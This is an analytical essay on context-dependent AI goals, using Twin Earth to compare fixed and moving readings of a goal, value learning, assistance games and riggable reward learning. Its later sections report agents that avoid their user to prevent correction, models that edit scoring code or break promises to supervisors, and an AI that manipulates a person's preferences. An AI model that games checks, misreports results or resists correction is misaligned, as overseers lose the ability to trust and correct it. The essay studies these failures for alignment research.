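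Here *P*(*e* | evidence) is the agent's credence that it is in environment *e*. The other factor is the expected value of *a* in *e*, which is the average of *G*(*e*)(*o*) over the outcomes *a* might lead to there, weighted by their probabilities. The agent chooses the action with the highest *V*. The formula gives each environment the same probability whatever the agent does, which is reasonable if the relevant facts are in the past but not if the agent can change them.

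### Filling the tank

Suppose the designers want a tank filled with "water", by which they mean the liquid in the lakes where they learned the word. The agent has a labelled supply of H2O and another of XYZ. Its credence is 0.9 that the lakes contain H2O and 0.1 that they contain XYZ. Filling the tank with the right liquid is worth 1, and filling it with the wrong one is worth 0. The agent can run a test that reveals what is in the lakes, but doing so subtracts 0.05 from the value of the outcome.

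| Action | Value if the lakes hold H2O | Value if they hold XYZ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with H2O now | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fill with XYZ now | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Test, then fill | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agent should test first. It should give up at most 0.1 in expected value to do so, because that is the chance that filling the tank with H2O straight away would be a mistake. If testing required giving up more, the agent should use H2O and accept the risk. The test also has to be reliable. If it were right only 95% of the time, testing would have an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, no better than filling the tank immediately.

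The calculation assumes that a correct fill is worth the same in both environments. If the environment is known, multiplying every utility by 100 makes no difference to the agent's choice. But if *G* assigned 1 to a correct fill on Earth and 100 to a correct fill on Twin Earth, filling the tank with XYZ now would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the agent would prefer it to H2O even though it thinks XYZ is probably wrong. So whoever writes *G* has to decide how much success in one environment matters compared with success in another.

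The agent's values don't change when it runs the test, because *G* stays the same and the agent only learns about some lakes. Ordinary decision theory covers this case. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) considers the harder case of agents who are unsure of their own values, and proves that under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values before acting has strictly positive expected utility. A context-dependent goal can turn some questions about what to value into questions of fact, but not where the designers' concepts are unsettled, as "rheumatism" once was. For example, testing the lakes wouldn't help if the designers had never decided whether "water" covers both liquids.

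### Which context counts

Now suppose the tank is on a ship. The designers write the goal on Earth, and the ship takes fifty years to reach Twin Earth. By then people from Earth have settled there, and their children have grown up using "water" for the XYZ in the lakes. Which liquid should the agent put in the tank when the ship arrives?

On the *fixed* reading of the goal, the context in which the designers specified it settles the target once, so the agent should use H2O. On the *moving* reading, we judge each outcome by the context it contains, so the agent should use XYZ. If *s* is the actual context of specification and *c*(*o*) is the context found in outcome *o*, then

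- the fixed reading gives *o* the value *G*(*s*)(*o*);
- the moving reading gives *o* the value *G*(*c*(*o*))(*o*).

In Chalmers's table, the fixed reading stays in one row, while the moving reading follows the diagonal.

We want different readings for different goals. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that is delivering a sandwich and has to find out whether the customer is at home or at work. If the customer leaves work while the drone is in the air, the drone should change course, as the moving reading implies. But if the ship is carrying water for a chemist on Earth who wants to study H2O, the settlers' use of the word is irrelevant.

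Some goals make little sense on the moving reading. Just as Oscar can't be two inches taller than he is, a warehouse can't hold twice as much stock as it does, unless it is empty. So on the moving reading, an agent told to double the stock would have to empty the warehouse.

One might object that *G* is unnecessary, because an ordinary utility function could do the same work if it applied to complete histories of the world. Let *s*(*h*) be the context of specification that occurs within a history *h*, and define

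*U*(*h*) = *G*(*s*(*h*))(*h*).

An agent that maximised the expected value of *U* would make the same choices as one that followed the rule for *G* on the fixed reading, as long as it couldn't affect the specification. The objection is correct, so a context-dependent goal is a way of writing a utility function rather than a new kind of motivation. Designers can use it when they can't say which liquid is right in each history but can say what would make a liquid the right one.

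### "My operator"

Sometimes the context has to include the agent's own position. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) describes two gods who each know every fact about their world except which of the two he is. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws down thunderbolts from the coldest mountain. Both want the world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also wanted to be the god with the manna, he would want something more without wanting the world to be any different. Lewis concludes that to desire something is, in general, to want to have a certain property. He calls such attitudes *de se*, meaning about oneself.

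Suppose two copies of one program are instructed to protect "my operator". One copy works for Alice and the other for Bob. If we treat contexts as centred worlds, both copies have the same *G*, which returns Alice's safety for one and Bob's for the other. If there is a flood and only one boat, they will compete for it, although their code is identical. They would have cooperated if the designers had told both of them to protect Alice, or to protect every copy's operator.

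A copy can also be unsure which one it is. It might restart after a fault, read a complete record of what is happening in both houses, and still not know whose house it is in. Lewis discusses a similar case of John Perry's, in which an amnesiac called Lingens, lost in a library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library without realising that he is Lingens or where in the building he is. The decision rule covers such cases if we let *e* range over centred worlds. If a copy has credence 0.5 in each position and can save only one person, guessing has an expected value of 0.5, so it should check its serial number first if the loss from checking is less than 0.5.

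The same distinction matters when a machine learns what people want by watching them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot can learn from someone's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". In Lewis's terms, the person wants to have the property of drinking coffee. A robot that copied this desire would want to have the property itself, but it should want the person to have it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix the problem by giving the robot the constant objective of maximising reward for the human, and they do so without mentioning *de se* attitudes.

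*de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* applies the philosophical distinction to AI. It writes the self-referring term as "me*" and argues that a statement containing it has meaning only within a particular agent's beliefs, where it connects with that agent's senses and effectors. *The Artificial Self* warns that human concepts of self and identity often fit AIs badly and need careful translation. An AI's operator might be whoever is typing, the business that deployed this copy or the company that trained the program. Designers of a program that runs in thousands of copies have to say which individual "my" refers to, which people rarely have to do because they don't have exact duplicates.

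### Learning a utility function

Several proposals in AI research already have roughly this form, although most of them came about without any reference to the philosophy of content. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described *value learners*, which are agents that are uncertain about which utility function is the right one. If *h* is a complete history of an agent's actions and observations, a value learner gives action *a* the value

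*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *a*) Σ<sub>*U*</sub> *P*(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*).

The agent considers each history that might follow, and judges it by the utility functions that would then seem likely to be correct.

Whether this amounts to the fixed or the moving reading depends on how *P*(*U* | *h*) works. Suppose that the correct utility function is already settled and the agent's actions only produce evidence about it. Then the rules of probability give

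*P*(*h* | *a*) *P*(*U* | *h*) = *P*(*U*) *P*(*h* | *a*, *U*),

and so

*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*U*</sub> *P*(*U*) Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *a*, *U*) *U*(*h*).

This is the fixed reading, with environments grouped by the utility function they return. On the moving reading, the later part of the history helps to *make* a utility function correct, as the customer's movements do for the sandwich drone. Dewey's formula allows both readings, so a designer who uses it still has to choose between them.

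Dewey's utility functions apply to histories of actions and observations, which leaves the problem of relating observations to things like lakes and people. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2011) suggested doing this in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its experience. It then searches the model for structures that match specifications written by its designers, and calculates utility from the state of those structures. For the goal that John Smith be healthy, the specifications might include a name, an address and some photographs.

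Hibbard's main example is an environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent has two sensors, which show two of the variables. Its goal is to make one of its actions match "the environment variable that is not observed". At the start, the agent doesn't know whether such a variable exists. But the sensors usually repeat a sequence of seven pairs of readings. Two true-or-false variables have only four possible states, too few to account for a seven-step cycle, so the agent infers that there must be a third variable. The designers' phrase then picks out that variable, much as the rule for "water" picks out a liquid.

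The agent can also override its sensors and show itself any readings it likes. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that agents whose utility depends only on their observations will do this. Hibbard proved that his agent won't, because it gets utility only by matching the hidden variable. At each step there is a 1% chance that the sequence will be disrupted, so if the agent blinded itself it would gradually lose track of the variable. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable environment, it would have no need to keep watching once it had learned the model.

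A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things. In the example, there might be no unobserved variable, or two. The agent may then fail, or keep learning in case it finds a match. Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in every environment, because the specifications are assumptions about what the environment contains. This resembles Brown's suggestion that content is narrow only relative to a set of environments. Hibbard, however, doesn't appeal to semantics. He assumes that some algorithm matches specifications to structures, and for "water" that algorithm would have to do everything a theory of reference does.

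In his later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard makes the people in the model part of the context. The agent predicts how each person in a possible history would rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings. This formula follows the moving reading, since the raters are the people in the predicted history.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a human and a robot who share a reward function

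*R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; *θ*).

The reward depends on the state of the world *s*, the two players' actions and a parameter *θ*, which represents what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and learns more from what the human does. In the terms used here, *θ* is part of the context, and *G* returns the reward function for that value of *θ*. Because *θ* doesn't change during the game, this is the fixed reading.

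In one of their examples, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If the human ignores the robot, the best choice is two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot may then conclude that paperclips are what matter and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. But if the human makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as if the robot weren't there is often not the best way to teach it.

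*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also defines an assistance game as one in which the human knows the objective and the robot at first doesn't. Both papers present this as a problem about games and learning, not meaning.

Twin Earth challenges the assumption that the human knows *θ*. If *θ* specifies whether the tank should contain H2O or XYZ, then Oscar, in 1750, doesn't know it. Even a perfectly cooperative Oscar can't teach the robot which liquid he wants by choosing between two glasses, because he can't tell them apart. He does have the rule, though. The formalism lets designers use *θ* to represent the rule and make the chemistry of his lakes part of *s*, about which the robot might know more than he does, but they have to set it up that way.

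### What "right" refers to

An AI might also have the goal of doing what is right, or what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal of this kind for a very powerful AI. His definition, quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment*, begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and covers only those of our wishes that would converge and fit together.

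Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a related view of what "right" means. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, but the fridge has only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what you know. The theory applies the same reasoning to your own mind, so that "right" refers to what you would want if you knew more, had considered more arguments and understood yourself better. The answer depends on a mind that nobody can describe completely, so we can be uncertain or mistaken about what is right.

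Arbital says explicitly that the theory uses the fixed reading. Its example is a pill that would make you want to kill people. According to Arbital, your *actual* mind determines what you mean by "right", so after taking the pill you would want to do something that isn't right. On the moving reading, killing would become right once you had taken it. Arbital's argument has the same structure as Kripke's claim that water would still have been H2O if the lakes had been full of XYZ.

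Arbital names Frank Jackson's moral functionalism as one of the closest earlier views. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, argue that moral words get their meanings from their places in a theory that ordinary people share, which they call folk morality. It contains clauses of several kinds:

- input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as that killing is typically wrong;
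- internal role clauses connect moral claims with one another, such as that what is best is always permissible;
- output clauses connect moral beliefs with action, such as that people who think they ought to give up meat tend to do so.

Let *T*(*M*<sub>1</sub>, …, *M*<sub>n</sub>) be the whole theory, where the *M*s are its moral terms. If we replace the moral terms with variables, we can define "right" as follows:

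*y* is right if and only if there are properties *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> such that *y* has *x*<sub>i</sub> and *T*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>),

where *x*<sub>i</sub> takes the place of "right" in the theory. No moral terms remain on the right-hand side. In principle, then, a machine without moral concepts could look for the properties that fit. Jackson and Pettit are explaining what moral words mean, however, and don't propose the definition as a goal for a machine.

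Knowing what fits the definition would not make an AI pursue it. According to Arbital, an AI devoted to making paperclips could know what is right and still make paperclips, without any error in its reasoning. Designers would have to give the AI the definition and also make doing what is right its goal.

Both views also depend on people's opinions roughly converging. Jackson and Pettit mean a *mature* folk morality, which people would reach after removing inconsistencies and attitudes they ought to give up. They allow that there may be several similar but distinct theories of this kind, in which case some moral disagreements would be merely verbal. On Arbital's view, too, people whose extrapolated wishes differed would be talking about different things when they said "right", like Oscar and his twin when they say "water". This is hard to believe of two people arguing about abortion. Even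 if it were acceptable as a theory of meaning, people building an AI together would have no single target to give it.

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* makes the clearest link between semantics and an AI's goal. It presents a goal function, written as a computer program, that takes a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The program finds the decision procedure that each brain carries out, works out what that person would value if fully rational, and identifies the events in the world that the person's concepts refer to. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that the last step is needed because each person's values start out in the brain's own terms, and the program has to translate them into their referents before it can compare or combine different people's values. Without the translation, an AI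 would conclude that the same liquid could satisfy both Oscar and his twin.

This is *G* almost exactly as defined above. But Ku assumes unlimited computing power as well as the complete model, so the program specifies a goal precisely, but nobody could run it. It also depends on a theory of content in which sense data refer to their own occurrence and all other content is built from them by logical and causal relations. A philosopher who rejected that theory would expect the program to return the wrong targets.

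### Named targets, sensors and rules

In the tank example, an agent with the goal "fill the tank with H2O" has no reason to run the test. By its own standard, filling the tank immediately is worth 1, and running the test first would only subtract 0.05. By the designers' standard, filling the tank immediately is worth 0.9. The agent would not look for its mistake even if it read in a chemistry journal that the designers' lakes were full of XYZ.

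An agent rewarded when a sensor detects clear, drinkable liquid does worse, since either liquid will set off the sensor. It may also find that it can trigger the sensor without filling the tank. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that agents trained on rewards tamper with the signal when they predict that doing so will give them full reward. The paper's alternative agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions for states of the world, so it doesn't seek a high reading for its own sake.

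The agent with the context-dependent goal runs the test because it could be wrong about its target and its goal makes that matter. This advantage depends on the designers having written *G* correctly. They might have referred to the wrong lakes, for example, in which case the agent would fill the tank with the wrong liquid. If the chance of such a mistake is above 5%, the expected value of testing first falls below 0.9, and the designers would have done better to name H2O. Giving the agent a rule for identifying its target is better than naming the target only if the designers know more about what makes something the target than about what the target is.

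*G* also doesn't record what the designers wanted the water for, which might be drinking, cooling an engine or an experiment. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a similar criticism of utility functions in general. They represent how much someone values an outcome but not why, so they lose information that a machine would need to apply the person's values to new cases. The rule for "water" explains why H2O is the target and XYZ isn't, but a designer who only wanted to cool an engine would have been happy with either.

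The words in the rule have to refer to something too. An agent can't use "the liquid in the lakes where the designers learned the word" unless it can find the designers, the lakes and the learning in its own model of the world. That model may come to have a very different ontology from the one the designers had in mind. The designers could write a further rule for each of these words, as Ku does by going back to sense data, or rely on the agent to understand some of them already.

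## Could the agent change the context to make its goal easier?

On the moving reading of a goal, an agent that can change the context may achieve the goal without doing anything its designers wanted. The fixed reading avoids this problem because it always uses the context in which the goal was specified, and nobody can change that context after the fact.

### Replacing the lakes

Suppose the agent knows that the designers' lakes contain H2O. Filling the tank with the right liquid still adds 1 to its payoff, but supplying H2O now subtracts 0.4. Supplying a different solvent subtracts nothing, and draining the lakes and refilling them with that solvent subtracts 0.1.

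| Action | Value on the moving reading | Value on the fixed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank with H2O | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Fill the tank with solvent | 0 | 0 |
| Put solvent in the lakes, then in the tank | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

On the moving reading, the agent replaces what is in the lakes. By its own standard this is not a mistake, since the tank then holds the same liquid as the lakes. On the fixed reading, it buys the H2O. Oscar's concept of water works more like the fixed reading because it depends on the context in which he acquired it, so he couldn't make a glass of solvent count as water by pouring solvent into a lake.

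The designers could forbid the agent to touch the lakes. But if the rule for "water" also depends on how people use the word, the agent might persuade them to call the solvent "water". It has a reason to change the context whenever changing it and reaching the new target would together take less effort than reaching the old one. Guarding the lakes makes the context harder to change, but a more capable agent may find an easier way to change it.

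Designers can't always avoid the problem by choosing the fixed reading. The sandwich drone, for instance, needs the moving reading. If its customer's office is easier to reach than the customer's home, the drone has an incentive to jam the office door to keep the customer there.

Forging evidence is different from changing the context. On the fixed reading, the agent gains nothing by writing a false report that the lakes were full of solvent, because the report doesn't alter what was in them. But if the designers wrote a goal whose target is whatever is written in the final report, then the report is part of the context, and the agent can change the context by writing it.

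### Rigging what one learns

Dewey's value learners learn their goal while already pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong with this. In the paper, a *reward function* assigns a number to each complete history *h* of actions and observations. A *learning process* *ρ* gives the probability *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) that *R* is the right reward function, given *h*. This definition does not require the history to reveal a fact that was already settled.

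An *environment* *μ* specifies how likely each observation is after each action. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some *η*, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every *R* and *h*

*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*).

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward functions go with that environment. If *η* gives a single reward function probability 1 in each environment, it is a function from environments to reward functions, which is *G* on the fixed reading. Otherwise *η* is still a fixed function, but it returns a probability distribution over reward functions that no further evidence about the environment would narrow down.

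The paper's main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer settles which reward function is right. Banking is the easier way to get reward, so the banker function is worth 10 and the doctor function is worth 1. What kind of learning process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If they are sure to agree, and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent just reveals which of two worlds the child is in.
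- If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't push the result towards banking. But the process is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes one function certain and asking him makes the other certain, so no *η* can fit both.

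Armstrong and colleagues call a process *riggable* if the agent's policy *π* (its plan for what to do after each history) can change the average reward function that it will end up with. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history onwards,

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *π*) Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) *R*

is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The child's process is riggable when the parents are sure to disagree in a known way, and unriggable when their answers are independent.

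A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose again that the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1. The banker function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father. The doctor function gives 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both functions, yet the child asks the mother, because her answer leads to a value of 9 by the banker function, while the father's leads to a value of 1 by the doctor function.

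Armstrong and colleagues prove that with an unriggable process, the agent's best policy is never certain to do worse than some other policy by every reward function the process might select. They also prove that for any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions with others, in a way that preserves averages, so that the best policy is certain to do worse in this way. Whether a riggable agent wastes reward like this therefore depends on which reward functions it is learning about.

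An agent can still make its goal easier when the process is unriggable. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. It gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

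A further theorem says that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, given a large enough set of environments. The two lead to the same best behaviour. When the parents' answers are independent, for example, one can construct an *η* that returns

- 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both parents would say "banker";
- 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker if both would say "doctor";
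- an equal mixture of the two if they would disagree.

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first and last functions equals the banker function. But nobody giving career advice has 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor in mind. The theorem also applies to the chess agent, so losing on purpose is the best policy for *some* fixed function from environments to reward functions. With an uninfluenceable process, the agent can't choose its own target, but the designers still have to make sure the function is the one they meant.

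### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using the example of an agent told to maximise a reward function written on paper in an envelope. The agent can't affect a reward function that was written an hour ago, but if someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own instead. If the goal is to maximise whatever reward function *would* have been in the envelope in an hour's time had nobody turned the agent on, writing its own is pointless. In general, the designers choose a default policy and tell the agent to maximise whatever reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

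Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is one step away and the mother two. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so its target is whatever she would say. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times and scored both agents by the mother's answer.

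| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer independent | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

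When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent chooses not to ask, because until it does, it gives each function a probability of one half and the money seems to be worth 5. When the mother is sure to say "banker", it makes a pointless trip to hear her say so, because only an answer she actually gives counts. The scoring favours the counterfactual agent, which is designed to target the mother's answer, but the standard agent's odd behaviour in the first two rows doesn't depend on the scoring.

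The same method would help with the sandwich drone. Its target could be wherever the customer would have been if the drone had stayed in its depot, so it would have no reason to jam the door. But if the customer sees the drone coming and walks out to meet it, the drone would still deliver the sandwich to an empty desk.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent may also be able to rewrite the program that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this a form of *reward tampering* and distinguishes it from exploiting a badly written reward function without altering it.

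One remedy they discuss, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge future states by the reward function it has now. If *Θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward function installed at time *t* and *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the world then, a standard agent at time *k* maximises the expected value of

Σ<sub>*t*>*k*</sub> *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; *Θ*<sub>*t*</sub>),

while the modified agent maximises that of

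Σ<sub>*t*>*k*</sub> *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; *Θ*<sub>*k*</sub>).

If we treat the installed reward function as the context, the standard agent follows the moving reading. The modified agent follows the fixed reading at each step, but if someone installs a different function before the next step, the agent will judge by the new function at that step.

How such an agent responds to future changes depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the installed function rewards rocks by mistake. The function changes to the right one if the agent visits the user. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

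| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Judges by its present function, and expects its later actions to follow any new one | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges by its present function, and plans as if its later actions will follow it too | neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and collects diamonds |
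| Is uncertain what the user wants, and tries to learn it | goes to the user, then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user does so to prevent the correction, not to make its goal easier. By its present standard, a future self that collects diamonds would be a failure. The agent in the next row has no reason to prevent the correction, because it plans as if nothing will change. The last agent treats the user's wishes as a fixed but unknown fact, as a robot does in an assistance game.

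These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input instead of the function itself, for instance by sticking pictures of diamonds on a camera lens. The remedy for this, like Hibbard's, is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world.

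### What a fixed target locks in

Testing the lakes can correct the agent's beliefs about its target, but not a mistake in *G* or in the context that *G* refers to. If a chemical spill had filled the lakes on the day the designers wrote the goal, the agent might go on filling tanks with the chemical long after the lakes had recovered. Armstrong and colleagues accept this drawback of their approach. They say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance.

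People's wishes also change for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of serving someone whose preferences can change, partly because of what the AI does. One is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is a version of the moving reading. In the paper's example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100 because by then he likes them. Any AI that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores higher by converting Bob.

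If the AI instead judges everything by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone when he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him the material and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave those preferences alone. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new preferences. The change in his preferences is a side effect of fulfilling his ambition. Similarly, an agent on the fixed reading has no reason to drain the lakes to change its target,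 but it might drain them anyway if they were the easiest source of H2O.

One reply is to make the rule allow for change. The AI could judge each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. If Bob lost interest in conspiracy theories on his own, the AI would respect that. But if an AI tutor or therapist had helped him think better, his improved preferences wouldn't count.

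Carroll and colleagues propose another rule, under which the AI may do something only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have. This permits influence that everyone involved would welcome, but in Bob's case it stops the AI from doing anything. They examine eight rules and find that each either risks bad influence or is too cautious. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable. If so, designers can't work out from the mathematics which changes in people's preferences are legitimate, so they have to decide that themselves and then put it into *G*.

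To keep mistakes correctable, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent learn its target by an uninfluenceable process, but plan as if nobody will ever replace that process. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing it. This seems to me a better answer to lock-in than trying to write a perfect rule, because the designers don't have to foresee their own mistakes. But they still have to notice those mistakes, and the agent might do a lot of damage first.

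The learning process can also cause problems. An agent with a poor model of how people express their wishes may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. An agent may also be too eager to learn. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one that forcefully interrogates its user.

### Do trained models interfere with their reward?

Many AI models cheat on tests without changing the tests. In one of the 17 experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid methods reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. Cheating of this kind is like finding a liquid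 that fools the sensor, whereas changing what fills the lakes is more like rewriting the scoring code.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three machine-learning tasks and let them edit every file, including the code that scored their work. The prompt asked them to improve the score and didn't mention tampering. The agents tried to change the scoring code in half the runs. Scoring the work with a protected copy of that code stopped the tampering from succeeding, though the runs took about 25–31% longer. The agents used small open models, and the study counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, so the result is weak evidence about what leading models do or why.

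More capable systems also produce such edits. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines records from five systems that repeatedly rewrite the software around a language model to improve its performance. In one of the paper's illustrations, two lines in a larger edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score. An AI auditor found tampering in 18.3% of the rounds of rewriting for one system and 84.6% for another, with the other three in between. These figures include misuse of test data, missing records and other faults as well as altered scores. On planted examples, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

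Such counts don't show what the models are aiming at. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

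A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading in documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the difference between its two rates came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty.

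A model that pursues whatever the grader rewards could have a reason to change the grader, because its target changes when the grader does. The model had no opportunity to do this in the promise test. In other tests, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions looked for the grading code or read it in up to a third of runs, but reading the code isn't the same as altering it.

Researchers disagree about how far cheating spreads to other behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model became misaligned in other ways after it read about ways to cheat in invented documents and then learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found much less spread when a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. That model sometimes found new ways to cheat, but otherwise did little beyond seeking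 reward where it was fairly easy to get.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Their goals may be closer to what the developers intended, or they may aim to please graders and avoid cheating wherever they expect graders to penalise it. These two explanations predict different behaviour only where the model believes that the graders and the developers want different things.

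## Does the function still return a target when the ontology changes?

A context-dependent goal takes a description of an environment as its input, and someone has to choose the terms of that description. Twin Earth is a new environment, but the old terms still fit it. The designers' rule refers to lakes and liquids, and Twin Earth has both, so the rule returns XYZ. It is harder to apply the rule if the agent replaces its whole model of the world with one written in terms of quantum fields. Nothing in that model is labelled "lake" or "liquid", so the rule has no input it can use.

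Suppose the designers wrote *G* for environments and outcomes described in an ontology *O*<sub>0</sub>, and the agent now uses *O*<sub>1</sub>. If some translation *τ* turns descriptions in *O*<sub>1</sub> into descriptions in *O*<sub>0</sub>, we can define a new goal function

*G*<sub>1</sub>(*e*)(*o*) = *G*(*τ*(*e*))(*τ*(*o*)).

The translation appears twice because the agent has to find both the lakes that determine the target and the tank it is filling. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding *τ*.

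### Counting carbon atoms

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why the task is still hard.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be turning its actions into its observations. These programs only have to predict the observations correctly. One of them may model every atom in the world, but there is no general rule for locating the diamonds in that program.

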